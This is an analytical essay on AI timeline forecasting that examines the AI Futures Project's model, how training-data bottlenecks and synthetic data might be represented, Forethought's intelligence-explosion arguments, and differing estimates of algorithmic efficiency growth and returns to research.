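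#### Experiment compute and the upper limit

The experiment-compute constraint is probably somewhat too tight. The model divides computing power in fixed proportions, so a company that runs short of experiment compute cannot take any from training. When readers asked why the company does not choose the best split, the modellers answered that they had wanted to look into it but expected other features to affect the results more. They also said that an optimal split might make the equations harder to solve.

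The equations also make AI's abilities level off as they approach the limits of intelligence, and they set a separate limit on research taste. In the project's simulations, these limits usually make little difference even to when superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task) arrives. They should matter even less for the Automated Coder, which comes earlier. Among the limits on algorithms, diminishing returns have nearly all the effect on this model's forecasts, as they did in Davidson's.

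### What Lifland adjusts by hand

Data does not appear in this chain because the model assumes it improves in step with algorithms. The modellers fitted β to total past progress, so gains from better data count as products of research effort, and the model projects that more effort will keep producing them.

In the first section's worked example, the milestone arrives in 4.8 years. If a third of the efficiency gains came from better data (an invented share) and those gains stopped today, it would arrive in 5.7 years. The delay would be larger if data accounted for more of the gains, or if a data shortage also made extra compute less useful.

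Lifland dealt with this outside the model, with an adjustment that added about a year and a half to the median and moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Measured from the end of 2025, the wait to the median grew by about a third and the wait to the 90th percentile by more than 60%. So he gave much more weight to scenarios in which something outside the equations goes badly wrong, rather than slowing everything down by a constant factor.

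A supplement lists all the adjustments he considered, but the post does not divide the year-and-a-half shift between his two main reasons, unknown model errors and data. He had some experience with model errors. His 2025 model had given December 2028 for a similar milestone, but he published 2030 instead and later thought 2030 looked more accurate. He wrote that data could be more or less of a bottleneck than the model assumes. Since he expected a data term to add only "a bit", data probably accounts for the smaller part of the shift.

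Part of Lifland's allowance for data is inside the model. A commenter argued that as tasks become harder to build for testing AI, they also become harder to build for improving it. Lifland replied that his later date for the Automated Coder partly covered this, and that he had also assumed successive doublings of the time horizon would get easier more slowly than he otherwise would have. A modeller who added a data term would have to reduce both allowances to avoid counting the same problem twice, but Lifland did not say how large the second one was.

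Kokotajlo used the same equations but made no separate adjustment for data. He considered it plausible that AI learns too little from each example, though he thought learning from a fleet of deployed AIs might make up for it. His one-year delay came from general caution and weighing several kinds of evidence. Readers therefore cannot tell from the model's output how much the two men disagree about data.

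In August 2026 the AI Futures Project (2026) published a revised model. Lifland again gave unknown errors and data bottlenecks as his top reasons for a later date, and he explained the data problem as he had in December. The model now simulates the leading AI's training run, because a better algorithm helps only after the company has trained a model with it. This change slowed the predicted progress after full automation of coding. It also supports Lifland's concern about unknown errors, since the modellers had overlooked a delay that seems obvious in hindsight.

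The August model has two more ways to set how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. One extrapolates coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers, and the other extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. Kokotajlo's parameters gave nearly the same date with all three methods, which made him more confident. But the methods differ only in how they set that requirement. They use the same input series, treatment of diminishing returns and assumption about data, so their agreement is no evidence about any of these. The revenue method uses revenue to measure how capable AI has become, not to work out how much compute a company can buy, so it doesn't make funding explicit either.

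Halstead's adjustment shows how much the estimated chance of a late arrival still depends on judgement. With his parameters, the August model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, which roughly doubled the chance that the milestone comes after 2034.

### The five-year gap

The December post also estimates how many years each change to the equations moved the forecast. It compares the new model with the one the project released in April 2025 alongside *AI 2027*, its scenario of rapid AI progress. The comparison uses the superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder. A superhuman coder is an AI as productive as a company would be if it had 30 times as many programmers, each as good as its current best and working 30 times as fast.

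With every parameter at its median, the old model gives January 2027 and the new one December 2031. (The old model had a second version, in which every doubling of the time horizon takes the same amount of effective compute. It gives September 2028, and the gap is then about three and a quarter years.)

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
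| Less acceleration from AI before the milestone | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and human labour | 1 year |
| Experiment compute as an input to research | 1 year |

The first row is not a constraint. More than half of its value (0.6 years) reflects the 80% time horizon growing more slowly than the project had expected.

The second row has two parts. One is diminishing returns, which the old model left out by accident. If AI doubled the pace of research, the old model permanently doubled the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. But a speed-up compares AI with humans working on the same problems, and those problems get harder. On AXRP, Lifland gave the example of an AI that would speed up today's research a million times but doesn't exist until algorithms have almost reached their limit. It would make very little progress then, although it would transform research if someone could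 bring it back to the present.

A simple example shows the size of the error. If research effort and the research stock both triple every year and β is 1, efficiency also triples every year and grows ninefold over two years. If AI doubles research effort from the start, the old model's assumption makes efficiency grow ninefold each year, or 81-fold over two years. In the research equation, doubled effort adds twice as much new stock but doesn't change the existing stock, so efficiency reaches 5 times its starting level after one year and 17 times after two. In the long run, AI's help leaves efficiency about twice as high as it would otherwise have been, and efficiency goes back to tripling every year. Only further increases in the speed-up could keep growth above that rate.

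The other part of the second row is a lower estimate of how much AI helps before it reaches the milestone. About half of that reduction corrects a bug, and the rest comes from a different way of filling in the values between today's AI and the superhuman coder. The post does not break down how much of the two years comes from diminishing returns and how much comes from these changes.

Slower inputs and experiment compute are constraints in the full sense, and together they add about two years. Adding diminishing returns brings the constraints' share of the gap to between two and four years, which is more than the year and a half that Lifland added by hand to the finished model. In 2025 he had already used his judgement to move his forecast from December 2028 to 2030, but the new model's median for the superhuman coder was later still, at 2032.

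The figures in the table would probably be different if the project had made its changes in another order. For example, slower compute growth delays the forecast more once the model makes experiments depend on compute, because it then slows algorithmic progress as well as training. The figures therefore don't show how much each constraint matters in general, and they are not grounds for assuming that a data term would add another year.

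Lifland and his colleagues were able to see without new data that their old model left out diminishing returns. Outside criticism had led them to problems in the model, which in effect assumed that research never gets harder. None of them believed this, and they say they had not realised the model assumed it. Writing out the equation for research stock forced them to choose a value for β, whereas a general allowance for error would have left the assumption in place.

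But a later date is not necessarily a better one. A modeller who searches for missing constraints will mostly find reasons for delay, and the AI Futures Project's own dates soon moved earlier. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount.

### "As fast as is technically feasible"

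Until August 2026, it was unclear whether the AI Futures Project's forecasts allowed for anyone deliberately slowing AI down. The project's supplementary material implied that they did, but the forecasters had not thought much about it, and some explicitly assumed no such slowdown. The project then decided to make all its forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, and edited the supplement to match. It considered this more informative than accounting for the likelihood of various levels of slowdown.

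The forecast gave government intervention as its example of an excluded slowdown. It did not mention a funding downturn, and its wording supports two readings. Read literally, it excludes a slowdown caused by a stock-market crash just as it excludes one caused by a government ban, because a crash does not change what is technically feasible. Engineers could still have built the data centres that lenders stopped financing.

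The model does not fit this reading well. Its compute series slows partly because investment cannot keep growing at recent rates, so the forecasts already include some funding limits. Applying the condition strictly would mean removing those limits, or separating the money that investors could not provide from the money that they chose not to provide, and the project did neither. By November 2026 it was describing its condition as the absence of a substantial deliberate slowdown, and a crash is not deliberate in the way that a treaty or a ban is. The more natural reading is therefore that the forecast allows for a funding downturn.

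Even on that reading, the compute series describes a gradual slowdown, and no equation gives the probability or size of a sudden fall in investment. Forecasters can account for such a fall only in their allowance for what the model omits, and neither Lifland nor Halstead listed it among his reasons. Whitfill and colleagues distinguished more clearly between what they assumed and what they modelled. Their forecasts assume that no software intelligence explosion occurs, while their model includes the slowdown in compute.

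The ambiguity affects how readers should adjust the forecast. Halstead gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. A reader might put the probability of a funding crash at 20% and think a crash would halve that chance to 30%. If Halstead's 60% assumes no crash, the reader should lower it to 54%. If it already allows for a crash, the same correction would count the risk twice.

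## Does training data need its own term?

Anyone who adds data to a timeline model has to decide what could run short. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* distinguishes shortages of quantity, quality and coverage. A developer that lacks quantity needs more of what it already has, such as encyclopaedia articles or coding exercises of the same difficulty. Data lacks quality when it shows the right skill at too low a level. For example, a model may have seen thousands of routine maths solutions but few in which an expert works through a hard problem step by step. Data lacks coverage when it doesn't show a skill at all, as when a model has read many finished financial spreadsheets but never seen how an analyst builds one.

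Researchers have mostly measured the quantity of training data because they can count the text on the internet. Nobody has a similar count of expert demonstrations or a list of the skills that existing data leaves out.

### The stock of public text

The best-known count comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024). They multiplied the number of pages in Google's index (about 250 billion) by the average amount of text on a page and got about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They then kept only 10% to 40% of that total, because much web text does nothing to improve a model. Finally, they multiplied what was left by up to five, because a model can learn from training on the same text several times.

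Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revised paper, estimates the stock of training data at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The largest training sets of the time had 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. If that growth continued, a single training run would use the whole stock in about 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

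The 2022 version of the paper projected that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Within two years, the projected date had moved four years later, mostly because of new findings about training. Researchers found that carefully filtered web pages train models at least as well as books and scientific papers, which raised the estimated stock fivefold. Training on the same text more than once raised it by another two to five times. The size of the stock therefore depends partly on training technique, and a forecaster who enters it as a fixed number is also making an assumption about algorithms.

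Villalobos and colleagues also considered other sources of text. Private messages and closed social platforms would bring the raw total to about 3,000 trillion tokens, but that would postpone the shortage by only a year and a half, and using people's messages would be a grave violation of their privacy. Paying people to write would cost too much. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

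Published estimates still differed widely in 2026. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the public internet holds only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and noted that training sets were already approaching that size. That is one-thirtieth of Epoch's central estimate and about the same as Epoch's 2022 figure, which did not yet count filtered web text and repeated passes.

### A hard ceiling on training compute

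The simplest data term is a cap. Training a language model takes about six operations per token for each of the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), so

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For a given amount of compute, developers get the best model by using about 20 tokens per parameter, which researchers call compute-optimal training. Substituting N = D/20 gives

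C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3D²

A stock of 300 trillion tokens therefore supports a training run of 0.3 × (3×10^14)², or 2.7×10^28 operations. (Villalobos and colleagues give about 5×10^28, because they use a stock of 400 trillion tokens.)

Epoch's stock of 300 trillion tokens already includes the benefit of repeated passes, so multiplying it by the number of passes would count that benefit twice. The multiplication is valid only if developers have 300 trillion tokens of distinct, usable text. If they trained on all of that text four times, and each pass improved the model as much as fresh text would, D would rise to 1,200 trillion. The ceiling depends on the square of D, so it would rise sixteenfold, to 4.3×10^29.

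Developers have published little about training compute since 2024, so the size of the largest current runs has to be estimated from trends. Villalobos and colleagues put GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 5×10^25 operations. Bengio and colleagues report that existing growth rates imply 10,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projected in September 2025 that the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the compute of the largest at the time. Together these figures imply about 5×10^26 operations for 2025 and, at four- to fivefold growth a year, roughly 3×10^27 in late 2026. This last estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a few.

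On this estimate, the largest training runs use about a ninth of what the text supports and would reach the limit in mid-2028. They have already reached it if the stock is 100 trillion tokens, and would reach it around the end of 2029 if the stock is 1,000 trillion.

The ceiling also depends on how many tokens developers use per parameter. They often use far more than 20, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. If they use k times 20, the ceiling falls to 0.3D²/k. Llama 3-70B, an open model from Meta, had a k of about 10, which would put the ceiling at 2.7×10^27, about the size of today's largest runs. According to *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 study of training methods, k reaches 100 in some frontier models. That would put the ceiling at 2.7×10^26, which the largest models probably passed in 2025.

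AI progress didn't stop in 2025. A forecaster who had used the 10-trillion-token stock would have done even worse, since the formula then gives a ceiling of 3×10^25, below GPT-4. A hard cap on text is easy to state and check, but it would have wrongly forecast a halt, because developers who ran short of one kind of data trained on other kinds.

### Making data out of compute

Much of what developers switched to was AI-generated data. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. The developer needs a supply of tasks and a way to check the answers, but not a human-written solution to each task. *AI in 2030* gives the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Its reasoning training used an estimated tens of millions of tokens of human-provided problems, from which the model generated trillions of tokens of attempts,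 or about 100,000 tokens for each human-provided one.

Training on model-generated data works best where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and programming. In creative writing, strategic planning or the choice of a scientific hypothesis, Bengio and colleagues warn of model collapse, in which errors compound as each generation of models trains on the previous one's output. Images, audio and video could also ease the shortage, though a frame of video usually contains less meaning than a paragraph of text. Epoch thinks they might increase the public stock of data tenfold or more, but only if training on them improves valuable abilities as much as training on text does.

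*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, describes further ways to turn compute into data. A model can spend longer on each answer, and the developer can train the next model on the improved answers. Simulators can generate experience for as long as someone pays to run them. The researchers think that if scaling drives progress, developers may be able to scale up data in the same way. The shortage would then be a source of friction rather than a fundamental barrier, though they don't rule out a slowdown in the next few years.

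By 2026 AI companies were paying heavily for tasks and demonstrations. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including reinforcement-learning environments. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. The companies are buying coverage and quality, and counting web pages can't show how much of either remains available. Forethought believes that scarce internet text held back progress in 2025 but reinforcement learning made up for it.

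### Data as a complementary input

A modeller can treat data as one input among several instead of as a cap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models AI capability as depending on algorithmic efficiency, training compute and data, each with its own effect. In an extended version, more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more data. A funding shortage could then cause a data shortage, which a model that assumes a fixed stock of text would miss.

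Whether slow growth in data holds back the rest depends on how well the other inputs can replace it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Cunningham and colleagues don't commit to a formula, but a standard one, the same type that the AI Futures Model uses for coding labour and experiment compute, shows why σ matters so much:

Y = [½K^ρ + ½D^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

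Y is the combined input to capability, K is every input except data, and D is now an index of useful data. Suppose K and D both start at 1, then K grows while D stays at 1.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Y when K has grown 100-fold | Y when K has grown 10,000-fold | Limit on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.77 | 4.8 | 8.2 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | None |

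When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a fixed supply of data eventually stops progress however much compute the developer adds. When σ is above 1, growth in K can keep raising Y indefinitely, and a data shortage only means that progress takes more compute. The value of σ also affects the feedback from better AI to faster research. At the start, a 1% rise in K raises Y by 0.5% in every row. After K has grown 100-fold, the same rise adds 0.01% to Y if σ is 0.5 and 0.9% if σ is 2.

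The 0.77 row is roughly what the scaling law behind the 20-token rule implies for model size and text. The law adds an error from having too few parameters to an error from having too little text, and each falls as its input grows, with an exponent of about 0.3. A larger model reduces only the first error. With text fixed, even an infinitely large model would improve results no more than increasing both model size and text about tenfold, which would take 100 times the compute. Epoch AI also got a factor of about 100 from a toy model with 300 trillion tokens. So even with no new data, models could keep improving past the 0.3D² ceiling, but developers would need more than 100 times the compute to match the gains from a 100-fold increase split between model size and text.

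That figure applies to models learning from ordinary text. Where compute can produce new data, as in programming, σ is probably higher and may exceed 1. For skills that nobody can check automatically, it may still be well below 1. The right value therefore depends on the milestone. The Automated Coder mainly needs skills for which synthetic data works best. The Superhuman AI Researcher also needs research taste, such as the ability to choose the right experiment, which a computer cannot easily check.

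Cunningham and colleagues make a similar distinction between narrow abilities, which improve algorithms, and broad ones, which raise economic output. They think data bottlenecks could hold back the broad abilities while the narrow ones accelerate. A forecast of full economic automation therefore needs a data term more than a forecast of automated coding does.

The evidence on σ is thin. Capability has risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute across many orders of magnitude, with no sign of the flattening that a binding data shortage would cause. But datasets also grew about 2.7-fold a year for much of that time, so the trend can't show what happens when data stops growing.

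Spending would be a better guide, because when one of two complementary inputs becomes scarce, its share of spending rises. Epoch wrote in 2024 that the leading labs spent far more on compute than on data, and that it would expect the reverse if data became the bottleneck. A year later, *AI in 2030* still listed compute as the largest cost of developing a frontier model and researchers' pay as the second largest. By this measure, data was not yet the main constraint. The measure has gaps, because developers scrape web text for almost nothing and pay for synthetic data partly through their compute bills. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no estimates of what the labs spend on data and suggest that the labs publish the figures.

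### Can a data shortage stop an acceleration?

Forethought's analysis is the most detailed argument that data will not stop AI from speeding up its own development. Forethought expects a scaling phase that lasts until AI matches humans at AI research, then a software intelligence explosion, then a phase in which AI learns the other jobs in the economy. Most of the argument is about the explosion.

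Forethought expects the quantity of training data to be only a minor constraint. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion extrapolate software progress, which means getting the same ability from less compute and less data. Past progress also needed more and more experiments, but researchers can reuse the same data across them.

Coverage is a harder problem. AI will reach parity with human researchers partly by training on millions of human-written posts and billions of lines of code about today's methods. Once it invents new methods, that material becomes less relevant, and AI may fall back below human level at using its own discoveries. Forethought calls the extra effort needed to overcome this a "paradigm tax". A written account of the discovery would not be enough, because today's language models train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. Developers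 would have to generate many varied examples of each new technique, or find training methods that need fewer.

Training data also faces what Forethought calls a human-quality ceiling. Developers have improved their data by filtering out poor text, paying experts for demonstrations and building tasks from real software, all of which draw on skill that people already have. To surpass the best human experts, AI must create better examples than any that exist, for instance by working on a problem for a long time and then training the next model on the answer. Forethought expects this to be slower but to work, since a person can often write a problem and check the answer without being able to solve it.

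Forethought concludes that both data problems lengthen every step of an intelligence explosion by the same proportion. For example, an explosion might take four months to go from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI, then one month to reach superintelligence. If data problems make each step take 50% longer, the steps take six months and a month and a half, so the second is still four times as fast as the first. Forethought would be surprised if data made the whole explosion take more than twice as long.

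The arithmetic is right as long as the handicap stays the same, but the handicap grows if better examples become harder to produce as AI moves further beyond human level. In Forethought's example, it would have to grow from 1.5 times to 6 times for the second step to take as long as the first, which seems unlikely. If the acceleration were more gradual, with steps that would otherwise take 4 and 3.5 months, growth from 1.5 to just over 1.7 times would be enough. The argument is therefore strong for someone who already expects a sharp acceleration, but weak for someone who thinks the feedback can barely sustain itself.

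If data and the other inputs are strong complements (low σ) and data falls further behind at each step, the handicap is not constant, because the return on better algorithms keeps shrinking, as in the first row of the table. Forethought's argument therefore depends on AI producing good data about as fast as it improves in other ways. That is plausible for AI research, where the developer has full access to the work and can measure the results. It is more speculative in fields where it takes years to find out whether a judgement was good. One reader objected that research taste has to keep up with a moving frontier, and that acceleration may be impossible until AI learns from about as few examples as people do.

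Some of the evidence supports Forethought's view. Training data in many fields has been getting closer to the best that human experts can produce, and Forethought thinks it plausible that software progress in those fields has not slowed. If so, passing the human level may not slow progress much. Forethought also considers that data quality may get gradually harder to improve as it approaches the human level. Past trends would then already include this difficulty, and progress beyond that level would be faster than those trends imply.

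#### The phase that timelines cover

Forethought is much less confident about the scaling phase. It says it did not focus on this phase, considers data bottlenecks there plausible, and acknowledges in its conclusion that they "might significantly delay automating AI R&D". Shortages in the quantity and quality of data already reduce the gains from larger training runs. Gaps in coverage could be a bigger problem, because developers have plenty of code but few records of how good researchers decide what to try. Skills learned through reinforcement learning still transfer poorly to other tasks. If that continues, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build separate environments for most parts of a researcher's large and varied job.

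For a timeline forecast, this concession matters more than Forethought's arguments about the explosion. The Automated Coder arrives during the scaling phase, and the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives around the end of it. If data problems lengthen the explosion from one year to two, superintelligence comes a year later, but the Automated Coder is not delayed. If instead a lack of research demonstrations delays human parity by two years, every later milestone also comes two years later. A forecaster who cites Forethought to justify leaving data out of a model of the Automated Coder is therefore relying on an argument about a later period.

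Forecasts of full automation also depend on how quickly AI learns jobs in the last phase. Forethought guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. It calculates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their work, AI would have about 300 years of experience of that job after four months. This would be enough only if AI could by then learn as efficiently as a person. Companies may also refuse to share data that gives them an advantage.

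### Better data inside measured algorithmic progress

Most timeline models count better data as part of algorithmic efficiency. Better data probably accounts for a large part of the measured efficiency gains; if its share were small, combining the two would do little harm. Beren (2025) argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, from experience in the field, that only a few recent improvements were algorithmic in the usual sense and that better data mattered far more than most of them.

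In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Epoch AI estimated software progress at about 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. At 10x, training a model like DeepSeek-V3 should take about a millionth of the compute it would have taken with the methods behind GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. The two models' designs don't seem different enough to explain that. Epoch attributed most of the gain to data, and some of the rest to methods that help more in larger training runs. Its example of what data can do was distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, trained this way, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute. But some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress, and Epoch was not convinced that its explanation fully accounts for the estimated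 gain.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* measured the gains from better datasets and better training methods separately. The study used one published training method and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one improved results as much as a 12-fold increase in compute would have, while switching from the 2019 method to the 2025 one was equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase. Measured in orders of magnitude, about two-thirds of the improvement came from data.

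The experiment used at most 10^19 operations per model, hundreds of millions of times less than a frontier run. Small models have little capacity to spare for useless material, so filtering may help them more than it helps large ones, and some methods help only in larger runs. Most of the later datasets were also selected from the same collection of web pages, and developers can keep gaining from better selection only until they have found the best one. The experiment left out reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which have contributed much of the recent progress. Two-thirds is therefore a reasonable estimate for the era of training on web text, but it is a guess for the present.

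#### Counting the same gain twice

Adding a term for improving data to a model whose efficiency trend already includes it counts the same gains twice. In the first section's example, effective compute grows by 1.03 orders of magnitude a year, 0.48 of them from efficiency, and the milestone arrives in 4.8 years. If two-thirds of the efficiency gain comes from data, the new term adds that 0.32 again. Total growth becomes 1.35 orders of magnitude a year, and the milestone arrives in 3.7 years, more than a year too early.

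A modeller who adds a data shortage but keeps the old efficiency growth rate makes the opposite mistake of assuming that algorithms immediately replace everything data used to contribute. To avoid this, the modeller has to first split the efficiency trend into 0.16 orders of magnitude a year from algorithms and 0.32 from data. If data gains then halve, the milestone arrives in 5.7 years, and if they stop altogether, it arrives in 7.0.

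Separating the two trends raises a further difficulty, because the gains may not multiply. When the experimenters changed both the dataset and the method, efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, but multiplying the separate gains of 12 and 3.7 gives 44-fold. The experimenters describe the data and method effects as mostly independent, because adding the two explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores, but they measured those scores at a smaller compute budget. Noise may account for some of the gap between 15-fold and 44-fold, but a model that estimates each trend separately and multiplies them could overstate their combined effect about threefold.

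The modeller also has to decide what drives each trend. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that many past dataset improvements look like work that automated researchers could do, by training models on different selections of data and keeping whichever works best. Those gains respond to research effort and fit well in the research equation. Cunningham and colleagues expect filtering to give a one-time boost, whereas developers may be able to keep expanding the supply of reinforcement learning data with AI's help. They also cite a more optimistic argument that most algorithmic progress has been "data-augmenting", meaning that it lets models learn more from the same data. If so, better algorithms relieve a data shortage, but they would do much less to relieve it if the measured progress came mostly from better data.

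For the Automated Coder, a cap on tokens would add little to a forecast, but a separate trend for data improvement could change it noticeably. In the example, halving the gains from data improvement delays the milestone by 0.9 years, more than half the time Lifland added by hand for data and unknown model errors combined.

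## How should limits on algorithmic efficiency be represented?

Algorithmic efficiency may stop rising at its present rate for several reasons, and a model needs a different term for each because they take effect at different times and have different remedies. Ideas may get harder to find, so that each gain takes more research than the last. Algorithms may approach a ceiling that no amount of research can raise. Or some gains may appear only in larger training runs, and would stop when training compute stops growing. Modeling any of these limits also requires an estimate of how fast efficiency is rising now, and published estimates differ widely.

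### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by fixing a level of performance and tracking how much training compute developers need to reach it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hernandez and Brown's 2020 study of the image classifier AlexNet found a 44-fold fall in required compute between 2012 and 2019. That study was the source of the 16-month halving time that Cotra knew about. For language models, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that efficiency had risen about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, meaning the compute requirement halved every eight months.

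For a while the estimates seemed to agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, compares that eight-month halving time with a guess of six months by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a figure of seven and a half months based on the falling price of using open models. Later estimates varied much more. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the published range at 3x to 60x a year. The table gives some of the main estimates, most of them from a list compiled by Epoch AI. It includes a second study by Ho and colleagues and one by Aaron Scher, both from 2025.

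| Estimate | Covers | Gain a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training | 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pre-training | 3.5x | 2x to 37x |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pre-training | 6x | 2x to 50x |
| Scher (2025) | Mostly pre-training | 20x | 2x to 200x |
| Epoch AI (2026) | All training | 10x | 2x to 50x |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) | Pre-training of small models | 1.6x | 1.5x to 1.7x |

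(Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. The ranges are not all of the same kind: Scher's and Epoch's are 80% intervals, the last row's is one standard deviation either way, and the others are 95% intervals.)

The ranges are wide partly because researchers have so few models to compare. One approach compares the training compute of similarly capable models released at different times, but this can give badly wrong estimates. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair would imply that efficiency rises by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, each year.

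The other approach fits a statistical model to many AIs at once and usually assumes that every developer has equally good software at any given date. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found differences of up to 61x in the compute that developers need to reach the same ability. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most compute, the approach underestimates the rate of algorithmic progress. If developers use extra compute to make up for poor algorithms, it overestimates the rate. Parker Whitfill calculated that, because of this error, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 estimate, as one of that study's authors acknowledges in Epoch's article.

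Only Epoch's figure, a best guess, is meant to allow for all of post-training, the later stages in which developers improve a model with reinforcement learning and other methods. Companies publish too little about how much compute those stages use. But the gains are large. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have.

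How much this uncertainty matters depends on how the forecaster sets the requirement for the milestone. If the requirement comes from outside the trend, such as from the human brain, the rate matters a great deal. In the first section's example, the milestone needs 5 orders of magnitude of effective compute and arrives in 5.8 years if efficiency grows 2x a year, but in 2.2 years if it grows 50x. If the forecaster instead extends an observed trend in ability, as the AI Futures Project does, the rate matters much less. A higher estimate of past efficiency growth means that each past gain in ability took more effective compute, so the estimated requirement for the milestone rises by the same proportion and largely offsets the faster growth.

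The rate of efficiency growth also matters when compute growth slows. Suppose the milestone is 4.8 years away on the present trend, compute growth halves after year 2, and efficiency keeps growing at the same rate. The delay is about 1.4 years if efficiency has been growing 2x a year, but only 0.4 years if it has been growing 50x a year, because compute then accounts for a much smaller share of total progress.

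### Ideas getting harder to find

The research equation represents this limit through β, which sets how much more research each gain takes than the one before. Lifland's thought experiment on AXRP, about an AI that speeds up research a million times, illustrates β's effect. Suppose raising efficiency tenfold requires a research stock a hundred times larger, and today's stock equals two years of work at the present pace. If the AI arrives now, a year of its work increases the stock about 500,000-fold and efficiency about 700-fold. If it arrives when the stock is a million times larger, a year of its work increases the stock by half and efficiency by 22%.

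Lifland placed his AI very close to the limit of algorithmic efficiency. This version has no limit, and the AI's contribution is small only because of diminishing returns. After ten years the AI has raised efficiency 2.4-fold, and it can keep raising it for as long as someone runs it, whereas an AI near a limit would achieve almost nothing in the last nine of those years.

#### The returns to research

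In their analysis for Forethought of how large a software intelligence explosion could be, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden measure the returns to research with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Their median estimate of r is 1.2, and their range is 0.4 to 3.6.

AI does all the research in their model, so research labour grows in proportion to software efficiency. Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below. In their equations, each doubling takes this many times as long as the one before:

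2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here p measures how much extra parallel labour speeds up research, and their median for it is 0.3. If we ignore any ceiling, then after efficiency doubles ten times (a roughly thousandfold gain), progress is about 40% faster with an r of 1.2, 4.5 times faster with an r of 3.6, and about 23 times slower with an r of 0.4. Their range therefore covers both an explosion and a rapid slowdown.

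Davidson and Houlden began with a measurement from computer vision, where efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They then adjusted it step by step:

- They doubled it to 2.8, because better training also makes AIs more capable, as well as cheaper to run in large numbers.
- They raised it to 4 for improvements in post-training.
- They lowered it to 3 because experiment compute would no longer be growing.
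- They lowered it to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get larger hardware on which to find new algorithms.
- They lowered it to 1.2 because returns should get worse as software approaches its ceiling.

The upward steps nearly triple the starting figure and the downward steps then cut the result by 70%, so a median just above 1 depends on several judgements that could easily have come out differently. Because of the last two steps, r already allows for a ceiling and for gains that need larger scale, so a modeller who uses the 1.2 figure and adds separate terms for both would count them twice.

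*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two things that r combines: capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is the amount of research it does per unit of compute on those tasks. An explosion needs returns above 1 on both, because efficiency gains alone eventually leave AI waiting for humans to finish the remaining tasks, and capability gains alone spread a fixed amount of compute across more and more tasks. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52), and an explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations.

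Tadepalli also calculated that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all the other inputs together would resolve 24%. The wide ranges in the table above are therefore the main reason nobody can say whether the returns are above or below 1. His model leaves out experiment compute and training compute as possible bottlenecks, so 49% is probably too high if either matters much.

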